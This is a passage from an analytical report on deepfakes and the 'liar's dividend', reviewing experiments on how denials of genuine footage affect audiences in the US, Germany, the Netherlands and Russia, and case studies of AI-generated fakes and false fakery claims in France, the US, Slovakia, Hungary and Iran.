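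Schiff and colleagues note that tools for generating synthetic media became widely available to the public only after their experiments. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) dates major breakthroughs to just before 2024 and reports that most people cannot tell generated text, audio and images from real content. During Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a doctored video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing on the eve of the vote, according to The Week's *Believe it when AI see it*. She still won. Fox News reported AI-made videos of welfare recipients as if they were real, according to *The Deepfake Democracy*, an article on a student site at the City University of New York.

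Viewers in 2021 had better reason than viewers today to think that a video of a politician was hard to fake. Players of Müller and Choong's speech game have since become more likely to call genuine recordings fake, but Shykula and colleagues' viewers were no more suspicious of genuine clips in newer collections than in older ones. The American result on video is therefore out of date, but how far it has shifted is uncertain. Rerunning the November 2022 experiment with the same clips would show this fairly directly.

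### A larger effect on video in Germany

The closest thing to an update is *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, by Grohmann, Halle and Appel. In early 2024 they showed people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, speaking with a slur and long pauses. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake, using the uncertainty strategy, or apologised.

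| | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Texas politician (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Connecticut politician (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seen as manipulated, Texas politician (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seen as manipulated, Connecticut politician (1 to 7) | 4.12 | 3.32 |

On average, participants rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 after the denial and 3.0 after the apology. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is very large for a single statement. However, Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing, and they note that a future study could add one. Without that group, the experiment can't show whether the denial raised the ratings or the apology lowered them. If silence would also have produced a rating of 4.2, the apology accounts for the whole difference,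 but if silence would have produced 3.0, the denial does.

In the American experiments, the uncertainty claim beat silence by 0.17 standard deviations and an apology by 0.10. These figures come from different samples, so they allow only a rough comparison between an apology and silence, but they give no sign that an apology did worse. The German gap over an apology is about ten times as large as the American one.

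The kind of scandal probably explains part of this. Someone who apologises for an offensive remark admits to bad judgement but may still seem capable, whereas apologising for being drunk during a speech means admitting to a lapse in the qualities the leadership questions measured, including competence and reliability. A large penalty for that admission would not be surprising.

Consistent with this, people who read the denial were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, and those who thought so rated the politician more highly. This shift in belief accounts for 0.20 points of the total 1.22-point difference, or about a sixth. The rest may reflect harm from the admission, or benefits of the denial that do not depend on believing it. The split is approximate because Grohmann and colleagues randomised the statement but not participants' opinion of the video.

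Still, the experiment shows that a denial can make people doubt genuine footage. Grohmann and colleagues think that participants gave the politician's statement the benefit of the doubt, as truth-default theory describes, and that the video did not make them suspicious enough to stop. They suggest that the American result differed because half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and familiar material tends to seem truer.

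On this scale, 4 means "undecided", so participants who had just read the Texas politician's apology admitting to the footage were, on average, undecided about whether it was genuine. Doubt about the video therefore did not depend entirely on the denial. Some participants may have found the clip odd for reasons unrelated to the statement.

The study's sample was also limited. Only 182 people remained after Grohmann and colleagues removed careless answers, and 62.6 per cent of them were students. They judged, in English, foreign politicians whom they mostly did not know and could not vote for. That kept party loyalty out of the result, which helps to isolate the effect of the denial, but loyalty is a large part of any real dispute. The experiment also left out Germany's strong public broadcasters. It therefore shows how some Germans react to a social media clip when no newsroom is there to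 check it, but provides little evidence of how resilient Germany is.

The deepfake claim had no detectable effect on trust in the media, but the sample was too small to reliably detect differences below about 0.42 standard deviations. The American difference between a claim of misinformation and an apology was 0.12, so a German effect of the same size would probably have gone unnoticed. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, with a correlation of −0.20, but either could have caused the other.

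Another experiment supports the finding that video is open to attack. Michael Hameleers and Franziska Marquart tested accusations of misinformation and disinformation against an authentic political video, and 788 people completed both rounds. The accusations made the video less credible, even when they came after a delay, and the effect lasted three days. Participants' policy preferences did not change. Milder accusations were more believable than extreme ones, which favours vague claims of fakery like Dastis's.

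### Doubted fakes that still do damage

Hameleers also led a study of fabricated videos in the United States and the Netherlands, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, published in *Communication Research* in March 2026. Petrova (2026) reported its findings for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

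In the 2021 experiment, more than 3,000 adults watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake, assigned at random. They answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Voice actors supplied the sound, and the pictures had small flaws.

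Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, yet they thought less of the politician afterwards. The politicians' own supporters lowered their ratings most, while people who already disliked the politicians had little room to go lower. Participants did not adopt the opinions in the fake speeches. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi but did not find it more believable.

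Showing that a video is fake may not undo the harm. Fact-checks in the experiment made participants believe the deepfakes even less, but did not restore the politicians' reputations. In a separate experiment, 2,085 participants saw fake videos of a politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. Perhaps a specific accusation is easier to correct than the unpleasant impression an extreme speech leaves.

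An earlier comparison in the same two countries, with 1,187 participants, found that deepfakes with plausible content were more credible, but those with implausible content did more damage to the politician they showed. Someone who wants to harm a politician may therefore not need a convincing forgery. In a distrust campaign, an obvious fake might both damage its target and remind viewers that videos can be faked.

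The effects in the 2021 experiment mostly faded within the week, but in a real campaign new clips would keep arriving. The audio and pictures would be much better than in 2021, so the experiment probably understates how many viewers would now believe a fake. It provides little evidence on whether believing the fake would add to the harm.

Other work suggests that video helps fabricated content less than people might assume. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that deepfakes made with a professional actor were about as credible as false claims in text or audio. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment on leading politicians such as Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, in which deepfakes did not clearly outperform the same stories in plain text. Format mattered more for denials in the American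 experiments, where a politician could usually limit the damage from a written report by calling it fake, but not the damage from a recording. A forger may therefore gain little from choosing video over text, but footage gave journalists much stronger protection against false denials, at least in 2022.

### Did the country make a difference?

The American and Dutch groups reacted to the deepfakes in almost the same way. Petrova notes that the United States is highly polarised, while the Netherlands has many parties and more trust in the press. The two countries are far apart on the resilience ranking, so their similar reactions are evidence against the idea that strong media protect people from the immediate effect of a fake. But each group saw a politician from its own country give a different speech. If the Buma video was more shocking than the Pelosi one, that could have hidden greater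 Dutch resistance to deepfakes.

*False failures, real distrust* reports a different pattern in a comparison of the United States and Singapore. Some participants saw a deepfake of an infrastructure failure, and a control group did not. Americans who saw it distrusted their government more than those in the control group did, averaging 3.48 against 3.19. In Singapore the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, practically no difference. Singaporeans started out less distrustful, so this result does not fit the prediction that a trusting public has more to lose.

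A significant effect in one country and none in another does not prove that the countries differ. The gap between the two effects is 0.29 − (−0.05) = 0.34, and its standard error is roughly 0.19, calculated from the reported averages, standard deviations and sample sizes of about 300 per country. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, slightly short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A difference between the United States and Singapore is likely but not established, and even an established difference would not show whether trust, press freedom, the quality of public works or something else caused it.

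### Imitation fact-checks in Russia

In 2022 a Russian pensioner told interviewers, "I can spot fakes easily." He was certain that someone had arranged the bodies for the camera in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian soldiers executed civilians. His argument came from channels that practise pseudo fact-checking, in which government-aligned messages copy the format of fact-checks to discredit criticism. The Russian state broadcaster RT opened a section called Factcheck in 2017, and similar channels multiplied during the pandemic and again after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

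Researchers with ethical approval from King's College London and the University of Helsinki tested what such messages do. They surveyed 2,949 Russians online between 26 September and 2 October 2023. Everyone read a news story that looked like a post on the messaging app Telegram, from an invented channel called *Nash Gorod* ("Our Town"). The design was 2 × 2 × 2, meaning that the researchers varied three things independently, with two options for each:

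- The story was about a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or about inflation in Russia.
- It took the government's side or criticised the government.
- It appeared alone or with a second post that debunked it.

This produced eight groups. The debunking post always took the opposite side from the story.

| Story | What it claimed | Who debunked it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | The Russian government was to blame | A pro-government channel |
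| Missile attack | Ukrainian air defence was to blame | An independent-looking channel |
| Inflation | Prices were rising fast | A pro-government channel |
| Inflation | The rise was minor | An independent-looking channel |

The pro-government posts copied the style of War on Fakes, a network of propaganda channels, while the others copied Provereno.Media, an independent Russian fact-checker. Both kinds used words such as "fake" and "truth", supporting pictures and several links. The researchers could measure the effect of each debunk separately by comparing people who saw a story alone with people who saw the story and its debunk.

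All four debunks made the stories less credible, by 0.16 to 0.47 points and by 0.25 on average. The paper describes the credibility scale both as 1 to 4 and as −2 to 2, so the largest drop is between 12 and 16 per cent of the scale's range. That drop came from the pro-government debunk of the story blaming Russia for the missile attack, and was at least twice as large as any other. The researchers think this debunk appealed to national pride by presenting criticism of the attack as an insult to Russia, but they could not test this with only two topics.

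People generally found posts more credible when they matched their politics, and the government's critics were especially sceptical of pro-government posts. But the format worked for both sides. A reader who sees a story and a debunk on a phone can judge them by little except their style and links, so a government can get a similar effect by copying honest fact-checkers' methods. Readers without a trusted newsroom find it hard to tell the government's debunks from honest ones.

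None of the debunks changed general trust in traditional or online media, which matches the American and German results. The researchers compared this with another experiment, part of a panel survey of Russians, in which general statements about the problem of disinformation did lower media trust. Attacking one story may therefore have a different effect from warning that disinformation is everywhere. If so, a campaign meant to make people give up on the news would do better with broad warnings than with specific denials, an effect the first liar's dividend experiments were not designed to detect.

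### Why critics became less willing to assign blame

The researchers also asked how far Russia, Ukraine and the West were responsible for the war, and whether the conflict was too complicated to say who was guilty. The last question reflects a phrase Russians often use to avoid taking a position, "Everything is complicated; we do not know the whole truth." Across the whole sample, debunks did not change how much people blamed any of the three, but they increased agreement, by 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2, that the conflict was too complicated to judge.

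Almost all of this increase came from people who opposed the government. It was 0.36 points among critics of Vladimir Putin and 0.43 among critics of his party, United Russia. It was 0.33 among people who supported none of the parties in parliament and 0.27 among people who distrusted television. Supporters and undecided people did not clearly change.

The researchers prefer an explanation that follows Wedeen's account of Syria. In Russia, blaming the government can be dangerous, cause arguments with friends and family, and feel like betraying the country. Critics therefore have the most to gain from a respectable reason not to judge, and contradictory reports provide one. Government supporters do not need such an excuse because their opinion carries no risk. Another possible explanation is that reading a claim and then its rebuttal confuses people, but confusion should affect undecided people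 at least as much as committed critics, and undecided people did not react.

This interpretation is tentative because the survey did not ask about fear or other feelings. The results did not suggest that critics were hiding their real opinions. The researchers reasoned that this would have made critics more evasive after reading posts critical of the government and more likely to claim support for the ruling party, but neither happened. Critics also did not seem more open-minded in general, since government supporters changed their ratings of the stories' credibility more often than critics.

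The debunks of the missile stories produced most of the effect, whether they favoured the government or opposed it. The effect of each kind narrowly missed statistical significance alone and was significant only when the two were combined. An accurate rebuttal of a government lie may therefore leave some critics saying that the matter is too complicated. This is a concern for independent fact-checkers, although the effect is small and the experiment did not include a long-trusted outlet. It also helps the government, which benefits more when opponents withhold judgement than when supporters become even more certain.

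The sample was more urban and educated than Russia as a whole, with 61 per cent having some university education compared with 26 per cent of the population. More than 62 per cent supported Putin. The news stories were text and pictures and did not involve AI, so the experiment did not test whether imitation fact-checks work better against recordings that could be AI-generated.

### Why these experiments are not a cross-country comparison

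The experiments' designs do not support ranking the countries, so the results do not establish that Germans are more easily swayed than Americans or that Russian critics are the most easily demobilised.

| | United States | Germany | United States and Netherlands | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2021 and 2022 | Early 2024 | 2021 | Autumn 2023 |
| Participants | 15,287 adults | 182, mostly students | Over 3,000 adults | 2,949 adults, mostly urban |
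| What they judged | Real scandals, in text or video | Real videos | Deepfakes | News posts with opposing slants |
| Who spoke against it | The politician | The politician | In some groups, a fact-checker | A debunking channel |
| Compared with | Mostly silence | An apology | A genuine speech | The same story alone |
| Main outcome | Support for the politician | Rated leadership ability | Opinion of the politician | Credibility and blame |

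Any one of these differences could produce the gaps between countries. The German effect might shrink to the American size if it were measured against silence, and Americans might react like the German sample if they were students judging foreign politicians. The dates also matter, because public experience of AI changed sharply between 2021 and 2024. The outcomes cannot be converted into one another, because a lower opinion of Nancy Pelosi and a greater reluctance to blame anyone for a war are different kinds of harm.

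National differences are also hard to see in these studies because participants in all of them mostly judged content without the newsrooms, colleagues and relatives they would normally consult. In that setting, press freedom and media trust could not protect people much, even in a country where both are excellent.

A true comparison would give people in every country the same test in the same month. Participants would watch a genuine recording of a little-known local official doing something embarrassing, after pilot tests had confirmed that each country found its recording about equally bad and equally easy to fake. At random, the official would then do one of the following:

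- stay silent;
- call the recording AI-generated;
- call it AI-generated, after which an independent newsroom that people in the country know confirms that it is genuine;
- call it AI-generated, after which an outlet aligned with the government agrees.

The difference between the first two groups would measure the liar's dividend. The other two groups would show how much an honest verifier reduces it and how much a captured one increases it, which the theories differ on. To isolate AI's effect, half of the participants in each group would first watch a short demonstration of what current video generators can do, and the other half would watch something unrelated. All participants would answer questions about their belief in the recording, support for the official and trust in the media, immediately afterward and again a few weeks later.

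The main difficulty is size. If each group has n people, the standard error of one country's effect is √(2/n) standard deviations, and the standard error of the difference between two countries' effects is √(4/n). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference D between them, the study needs:

n = (2.8 × 2 ÷ D)²

If a denial gains 0.17 in one country, as in the American text experiments, and half that in another, D is 0.085. Each group would then need about 4,300 people, or more than 17,000 per country with four groups.

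Even that would compare only two countries, which differ in many ways besides their media. A better design would use more countries with fewer people in each. The OECD's Truth Quest survey recruited about 1,940 people in each of 21 countries, enough for four groups of 485. With groups of that size, each country's effect would be accurate to about ±0.13 standard deviations. These estimates would be too rough to rank countries with similar effects, but they could show a pattern across all 21 if the sample included countries with captured media and countries with free media, at both high and low levels of trust.

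Countries with captured media are the hardest places to run such a study. The Russian researchers could reach participants partly because the state would need considerable time to fully censor the country's large polling industry. Where censorship is more thorough, no newsroom would be free to give the independent verdict, and asking participants to judge an embarrassing recording of an official could put them at risk.

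## Cases where independent media could check the evidence

Outside experiments, disputes over fakes involve newsrooms, rival politicians and eyewitnesses. France, the United States, Slovakia and Hungary have had such disputes since 2023, and in each country some journalists were free to check the evidence and publish their findings. The same five questions apply to every case: what someone fabricated or called fabricated, who spread the fake or made the accusation, who could check it and how fast, whether people believed the check, and what followed.

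### France

Protests over the cost of living in France turned into rioting and looting on 17 October 2026. Euronews published *France reels after cost-of-living protests see widespread violence* (2026) the next day, and the Swiss news site Blick reported that 2,628 people had been detained. Donald Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence and urged President Emmanuel Macron to close France's borders.

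Macron replied on 21 October, during a visit to Qatar, that foreign manipulation of information had followed the looting. He said AI-generated images had shown "scenes that never actually happened in France" and that stories of an invasion by migrants and Islamists were completely false. *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, notes that he did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

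Fact-checkers had already exposed some of them. The most widely shared picture seemed to show an elderly couple in their underwear beside masked rioters. It illustrated a story that Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the news channel BFMTV, had told live on the evening of the 17th. He said he had just read in a police message that attackers had robbed a couple aged 80 and left them almost naked on the Place de la République. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) transcribes the clip, in which Rizet does not say he saw the attack himself.

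The picture came from an Israeli account, which posted it the same day. As Summers recounts in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* (2026), the post carried a flag for AI content and placed the couple near the presidential palace. The publisher later told the BBC that its team had made the picture with ChatGPT. Other accounts shared it without the flag, and one said on 18 October that it showed police helping the couple. It eventually drew 10 million views.

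Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*, listed the couple among the AI images circulating from the protests early on the morning of 19 October. Lead Stories published its check the same day. So did Maldita.es, the Spanish organisation whose Maldito Bulo team had checked the Catalan pictures in 2017, in *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026). Lead Stories uploaded the picture to two public tools, OpenAI's checker and one that looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and that OpenAI and other companies add to their models' output. Both tools identified the picture as AI-generated.

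The Paris prosecutor's office said it had received no report of an attack on such a couple, which weakens Rizet's story without disproving it. Zaki (2026), in *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France*, writes that BFMTV relayed the image, but the clip that Lead Stories examined shows only live street scenes. BFMTV seems to have broadcast an unconfirmed story, and other people supplied the fake evidence for it.

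Fact-checkers found more fakes over the following days. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) and *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) cover two of them, and Turcev's *Cette image aérienne de Paris en feu* (2026) covers another. Some misleading footage was genuine but came from elsewhere.

| What people saw | What it was | Main evidence | Date of check or correction |
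|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly couple robbed of their clothes | AI image of an unconfirmed attack | Watermark, maker's admission | 19 October |
| Palestinian flags and fireworks at the Eiffel Tower | AI image | Watermark, visual errors | 19 October |
| Paris burning, seen from the air | AI image | Watermark, no River Seine | 22 October |
| Protester dressed as the Pink Panther | AI images and videos | Watermark, garbled text, reused protest photos | 23 October |
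| Protesters putting on masks "in Paris" | Real footage from Tirana, Albania | Channel's own correction | 24 October, after about 15 minutes |
| Water cannon "in Lyon" | Real footage from Tirana | Presenter's own correction | 24 October, after 3 minutes |

The French television channels CNews and Franceinfo made the last two errors, during a second day of protests. The CNews presenter had described the masked Albanians as future rioters. He blamed a mix-up of international video feeds in the control room and apologised on air. *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* (Lee and Summers, 2026) also reports that old, unrelated footage circulated alongside the AI material, which viewers looking only for signs of AI would have missed.

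The looting was real. Euronews' *Shopkeepers defend their livelihood from masked looters during the French riots* (2026) shows it, and Macron did not deny that it happened. He was right that AI images had circulated, but like Alfonso Dastis on Catalonia, he spoke of fakes in general. His listeners could not tell from this whether a clip of masked looters was fake, and a president benefits if people doubt the pictures of recent riots in his country. Macron could have cited the case of the elderly couple, since fact-checkers had published their findings two days earlier.

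He also combined two claims that need different evidence. A watermark can show whether a picture is synthetic, but journalists would need arrest records and reporting from the streets to establish who took part in a riot. That reporting was dangerous enough that the Swiss broadcaster RTS sent bodyguards with its reporters.

His talk of foreign manipulation goes further than the evidence about the couple supports. The picture came from abroad, but its maker flagged it as AI content and admitted to making it, which a covert operation would be unlikely to do. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Macron warnt vor KI-Bildern und Manipulation durch ausländische Politiker* (2026), Macron himself saw no direct foreign interference in the riots. Loupia reports that elected politicians and a police union in France shared AI images without checking them.

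France's free press therefore checked the fakes well, taking less than two days for the most popular one. Nobody measured how many of the people behind those 10 million views saw or believed a correction. The fake reached Australia, where a man used it in a video about the riots and called the scene a humiliation for Western civilisation. France's broadcasting regulator, Arcom, urged television channels to be more vigilant. Its response dealt with what the channels had aired but did nothing about the accounts on X that had spread the picture.

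### The United States

French officials complained about fakes, and some carelessly shared a few, but the White House published one deliberately. In January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. The account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest, and the official White House account then posted a realistic altered version that showed Levy Armstrong in tears.

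The altered picture was easy to check because the government had published the original first. Anyone could compare the two, and the press was free to report the difference. White House officials did not try to defend the picture as genuine. According to *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, the deputy communications director replied that "the memes will continue", and a deputy press secretary shared a post mocking the critics.

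That reply leaves a fact-checker with little to do. Fact-checkers can show that a picture is altered, but a "meme" isn't presented as accurate, so they seem to have missed the joke. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said the label was presumably meant to protect officials from criticism for posting manipulated media. He found the purpose of the altered arrest photograph much more ambiguous than that of the cartoonish AI images the White House had posted before.

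Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, thought that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the picture as a meme at once, while older people might think it was real and ask their children or grandchildren about it. He also said that angry reactions help a post go viral. If he is right, criticism from newspapers that the president's supporters dislike helps to spread the post, and so does a fact-check.

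No survey measured how the picture affected Levy Armstrong's reputation. In the Dutch and American experiments with fake speeches, viewers thought less of a politician even when they doubted the video, so a correction may not have undone any damage. She was also a private citizen whom many viewers were seeing for the first time, whereas the experiments used politicians whom people already had opinions about.

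American officials have also dismissed genuine footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing objects out of an upper window of the White House. The president's press team told reporters that a contractor had been doing maintenance, which confirmed the footage was real. Trump then said it was probably AI-generated, and added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

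Little was at stake, and reporters quickly compared the two official answers. But the remark is a clear example of the liar's dividend because Trump described the tactic while using it. His denial is consistent with the American experiments, in which calling a video a deepfake mostly failed to help the politician. However, those experiments did not involve a sitting president with a large following or test what happens when his own staff contradict him.

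A government that publishes fakes also makes its own statements less useful to fact-checkers. French fact-checkers could ask the Paris prosecutor's office whether anyone had reported an attack on the couple, and readers had reason to take the answer seriously. If the Department of Homeland Security says that a video of an arrest in the United States is fake, it may be telling the truth, but the altered picture of Levy Armstrong gives people a reason to doubt the department. Newsrooms can rely more on witnesses, court filings and their own footage, but that takes longer.

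The original photograph was public only because Noem's account had posted it. If the government had released just the altered version, journalists would have needed another record of the arrest to check it against, from a bystander or the officers. Official photographs often show scenes that no outsider could film, so a government has opportunities for fabrication that an anonymous account lacks.

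Distrust of the press makes this easier, because many of the president's supporters will not believe a newsroom's proof, and the White House has told them that the picture was a joke. Ramesh Srinivasan, of the University of California, Los Angeles, worries that officials who share such content give others in positions of power permission to do the same. There is little evidence of this, although AI-edited pictures from across the political spectrum were already spreading after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis that month.

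### Slovakia

The Slovak case has become the standard example of a deepfake that may have changed an election. On 28 September 2023, two days before the parliamentary vote, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the independent newspaper Denník N. The supposed plan included buying votes from the Roma minority.

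Šimečka and Tódová immediately said that the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it was made with AI. But Slovakia has a 48-hour quiet period before polls open, when politicians and the media are supposed to stay silent about the campaign, so the correction was hardest to spread when people most needed it. Facebook's ban on manipulated media did not cover the recording either, because it applied to video and not audio.

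Using Tódová as the second voice was also damaging because it implicated a reporter at Denník N, one of the newsrooms best placed to investigate the recording, in the plot. A listener who half believed the recording had a reason to ignore anything the newspaper published about it. A foreign agency such as AFP did not have that problem, but fewer Slovaks read it.

Šimečka's denial was true, but a guilty politician would have said the same thing. Voters used to hearing politicians blame AI would have had less reason to believe him. False claims that recordings are fake thus harm honest targets of fabricated content as well as people who want to use genuine recordings.

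Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9 per cent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0. Fico had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Final polls had shown a closer race and exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia first, so some commentators asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

The exit polls are poor evidence that the recording changed the result. Pollsters interview people after they have voted, so their answers should already reflect any votes the recording changed. If an exit poll is wrong, the more likely reason is that some parties' voters are less willing to answer. The size of Smer's lead also counts against the claim. If the recording moved people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, creating the whole lead would have required about 2.5 per cent of all voters to switch, or roughly one in eight of Šimečka's potential supporters. If it only persuaded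 his supporters to stay at home, it would have had to discourage more than one in five.

A much smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico came first but needed two partners to govern. One of them, the nationalist Slovak National Party, received 5.6 per cent of the vote, just above the 5 per cent threshold for entering parliament. Without its ten seats, he would have had no majority. If the recording won the party about 0.7 per cent of the national vote, it could have decided who governed. There is no evidence that it did, but the margin was small enough that a confident claim of no effect is as hard to defend as a confident claim that the recording swung the election.

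In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue that attention to the recording obscures what had already made Slovaks receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Trust was low, and politicians whom people did trust had been spreading or endorsing similar messages. In their view, the recording repeated a story that many voters had heard from people with far more influence than an anonymous account. They also call for more research on messaging apps, where outsiders can see little of what people share.

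Their argument explains the result persuasively, and it is consistent with Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that demand and reputation matter more than technology. It is weaker evidence that the recording had no effect. As Tay and colleagues would point out, a fake may work because people are already distrustful, and a late recording that seems to confirm what politicians have been saying could reinforce their message. Nobody can separate the recording's effect from that of existing distrust without knowing who heard the recording and how they would otherwise have voted.

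The argument about votes also leaves out the harm most relevant to a distrust campaign. The recording portrayed the election as corrupt. The accusation had little further use because the accused party, Progressive Slovakia, lost. If it had won narrowly, Smer's supporters would already have had a reason to reject the result, even if the recording had changed no votes.

### Hungary

The Hungarian election of April 2026 tested a captured media system in which independent outlets had survived. The government and its allies used AI openly. In October 2025, Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director, shared an AI-generated video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint.

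In February 2026, the Budapest branch of the governing party, Fidesz, published another kind of AI video, in which a little girl waits for her father to come home and soldiers then execute him in a war. The party's campaign claimed that a victory for Magyar would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine.

Verifiers could deal with the first video fairly easily, because Magyar could deny it and outlets such as Telex could tell readers who trusted them that he had said no such thing. The second video dramatised a prediction, so it contained no claim that verifiers could test. Viewers would have gained nothing useful from proof that the soldiers were synthetic. The useful response was to dispute the prediction through ordinary political argument.

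On 12 April, Magyar's party, Tisza, won the election and ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. Orbán's government lost despite controlling most of the media and producing a great deal of synthetic content, which is good evidence that such content does not reliably decide elections in captured media systems.

It is much weaker evidence about why Orbán lost. Hungarians voted after years of weak growth, high prices and corruption scandals. Independent outlets may have protected people from the videos, which would fit Peißker and colleagues' advice to distrust captured media. The videos may also have been unpersuasive to begin with, saved Fidesz some votes in an election it would otherwise have lost by more, or backfired by making the government look desperate. The election result is consistent with all four explanations.

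General scepticism was also of limited use to Orbán's allies, who needed Hungarians to distrust Telex in particular. A campaign that lowered trust in "the media" would have hurt both the government's critics and its own channels, which Hungarians already trusted least.

### What these cases cannot show

The four cases are famous because each involved a close election, a president, or a picture that drew millions of views. Fakes that nobody noticed do not get written up, so a collection of case studies exaggerates how much fakes usually matter.

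Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, give a better idea of the usual mix of cases. They reviewed 112 articles that the fact-checking charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI had, or might have, produced. They judged that 46 of the items had a substantive potential to cause harm, for instance by contributing to unrest or financial loss. The other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim for it to have an effect and in 19 because the subject was inconsequential.

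Even that sample probably overstates the danger, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking. Researchers also judged the 46 items only to be potentially harmful, and fact-checkers could unequivocally establish AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 checks. Full Fact's readers therefore learn about a mixture of AI fakes, human-made fakes and content of uncertain origin.

The French cases have a similar bias. All the AI images in the table carried a watermark, which is partly why checkers could expose them quickly and with confidence. Fakes made with a downloadable model and without a watermark would have taken more work to expose. Some may have escaped notice, so we know how fast French fact-checkers worked only for the fakes they caught.

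False claims of fakery are harder still to count. When a denial fails, journalists report that a politician lied about a genuine recording, but when it succeeds completely, everyone accepts that the recording was fake and it is recorded as an exposed fabrication. The documented examples are therefore mostly failed denials, such as Trump's remark about the White House window. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied false content, so their collection would not reveal the successful ones either.

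Successful denials should be rarer where independent newsrooms can look for the original footage and witnesses, which is one reason to expect the liar's dividend to be smaller in France than in Iran or Sudan. But these newsrooms also expose failed denials, so a country with good journalism could appear to have more politicians falsely claiming that real evidence is AI-generated simply because its reporters catch them.

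The most basic limit is that nobody can observe Slovakia's September 2023 election without the recording, or Hungary's election without the videos. People tend to judge the effect by the election result instead, so the Slovak recording looks powerful because the side it helped won, and the Hungarian videos look harmless because the side that made them lost. If a few more Slovaks had voted for the opposition, commentators could have described the same recording as a failure.

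Researchers could reduce this problem by surveying the same group of people regularly throughout a campaign. They would then know what each person believed before a fake or a denial appeared. They could compare people who came across it with similar people who had not, and ask both groups a few weeks later whether they had seen a correction and believed it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who use Telegram differ from people who do not. A platform could make a better comparison by showing a fact-check to a randomly chosen group of users a few hours before others.

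Such a study would also have to include disputes that drew little attention. A year-long panel could log every contested recording that reached, say, one per cent of its members, whether or not it later became news. That would give the first reasonable estimate of how often checks arrive in time and how often the public ignores them.

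## Cases in wars and where independent media could not check the evidence

In Iran, Sudan, Gabon and Myanmar, disputes over photographs and recordings arose where officials had a record of deceiving the public and where censorship, war or an internet shutdown hampered reporters. French fact-checkers could reasonably trust answers from the Paris prosecutor's office, but people in these four countries rarely had an official source like that. Those who knew what had happened were often the least able to publish it.

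### Iran: warnings during a blackout

Israel began striking Iran on 13 June 2025, and by 18 June the Iranian authorities had cut most of the country off from the internet. When some connections returned on 21 June, a resident of Sattar Khan, a neighbourhood of Tehran, sent WhatsApp messages to Alimardani and Gregory, who work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence. He told them that Israel had nothing to do with people like him, and that if the clerics didn't kill them, Israel certainly wouldn't (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025, *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*). Days earlier, Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family in the same neighbourhood. HRANA, an Iranian human rights group based in the United States, estimated that at least 417 civilians had died by 25 June.

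Both sides in the war had encouraged his mistake. During the blackout, Iranians relied almost entirely on state news, which played down the bombing and urged people to carry on as normal. When the internet came back, they saw Israeli messages describing "precision strikes" carried out in the interests of the Iranian people. He distrusted the clerics but had no better source, and his distrust may have made the Israeli version easier to accept.

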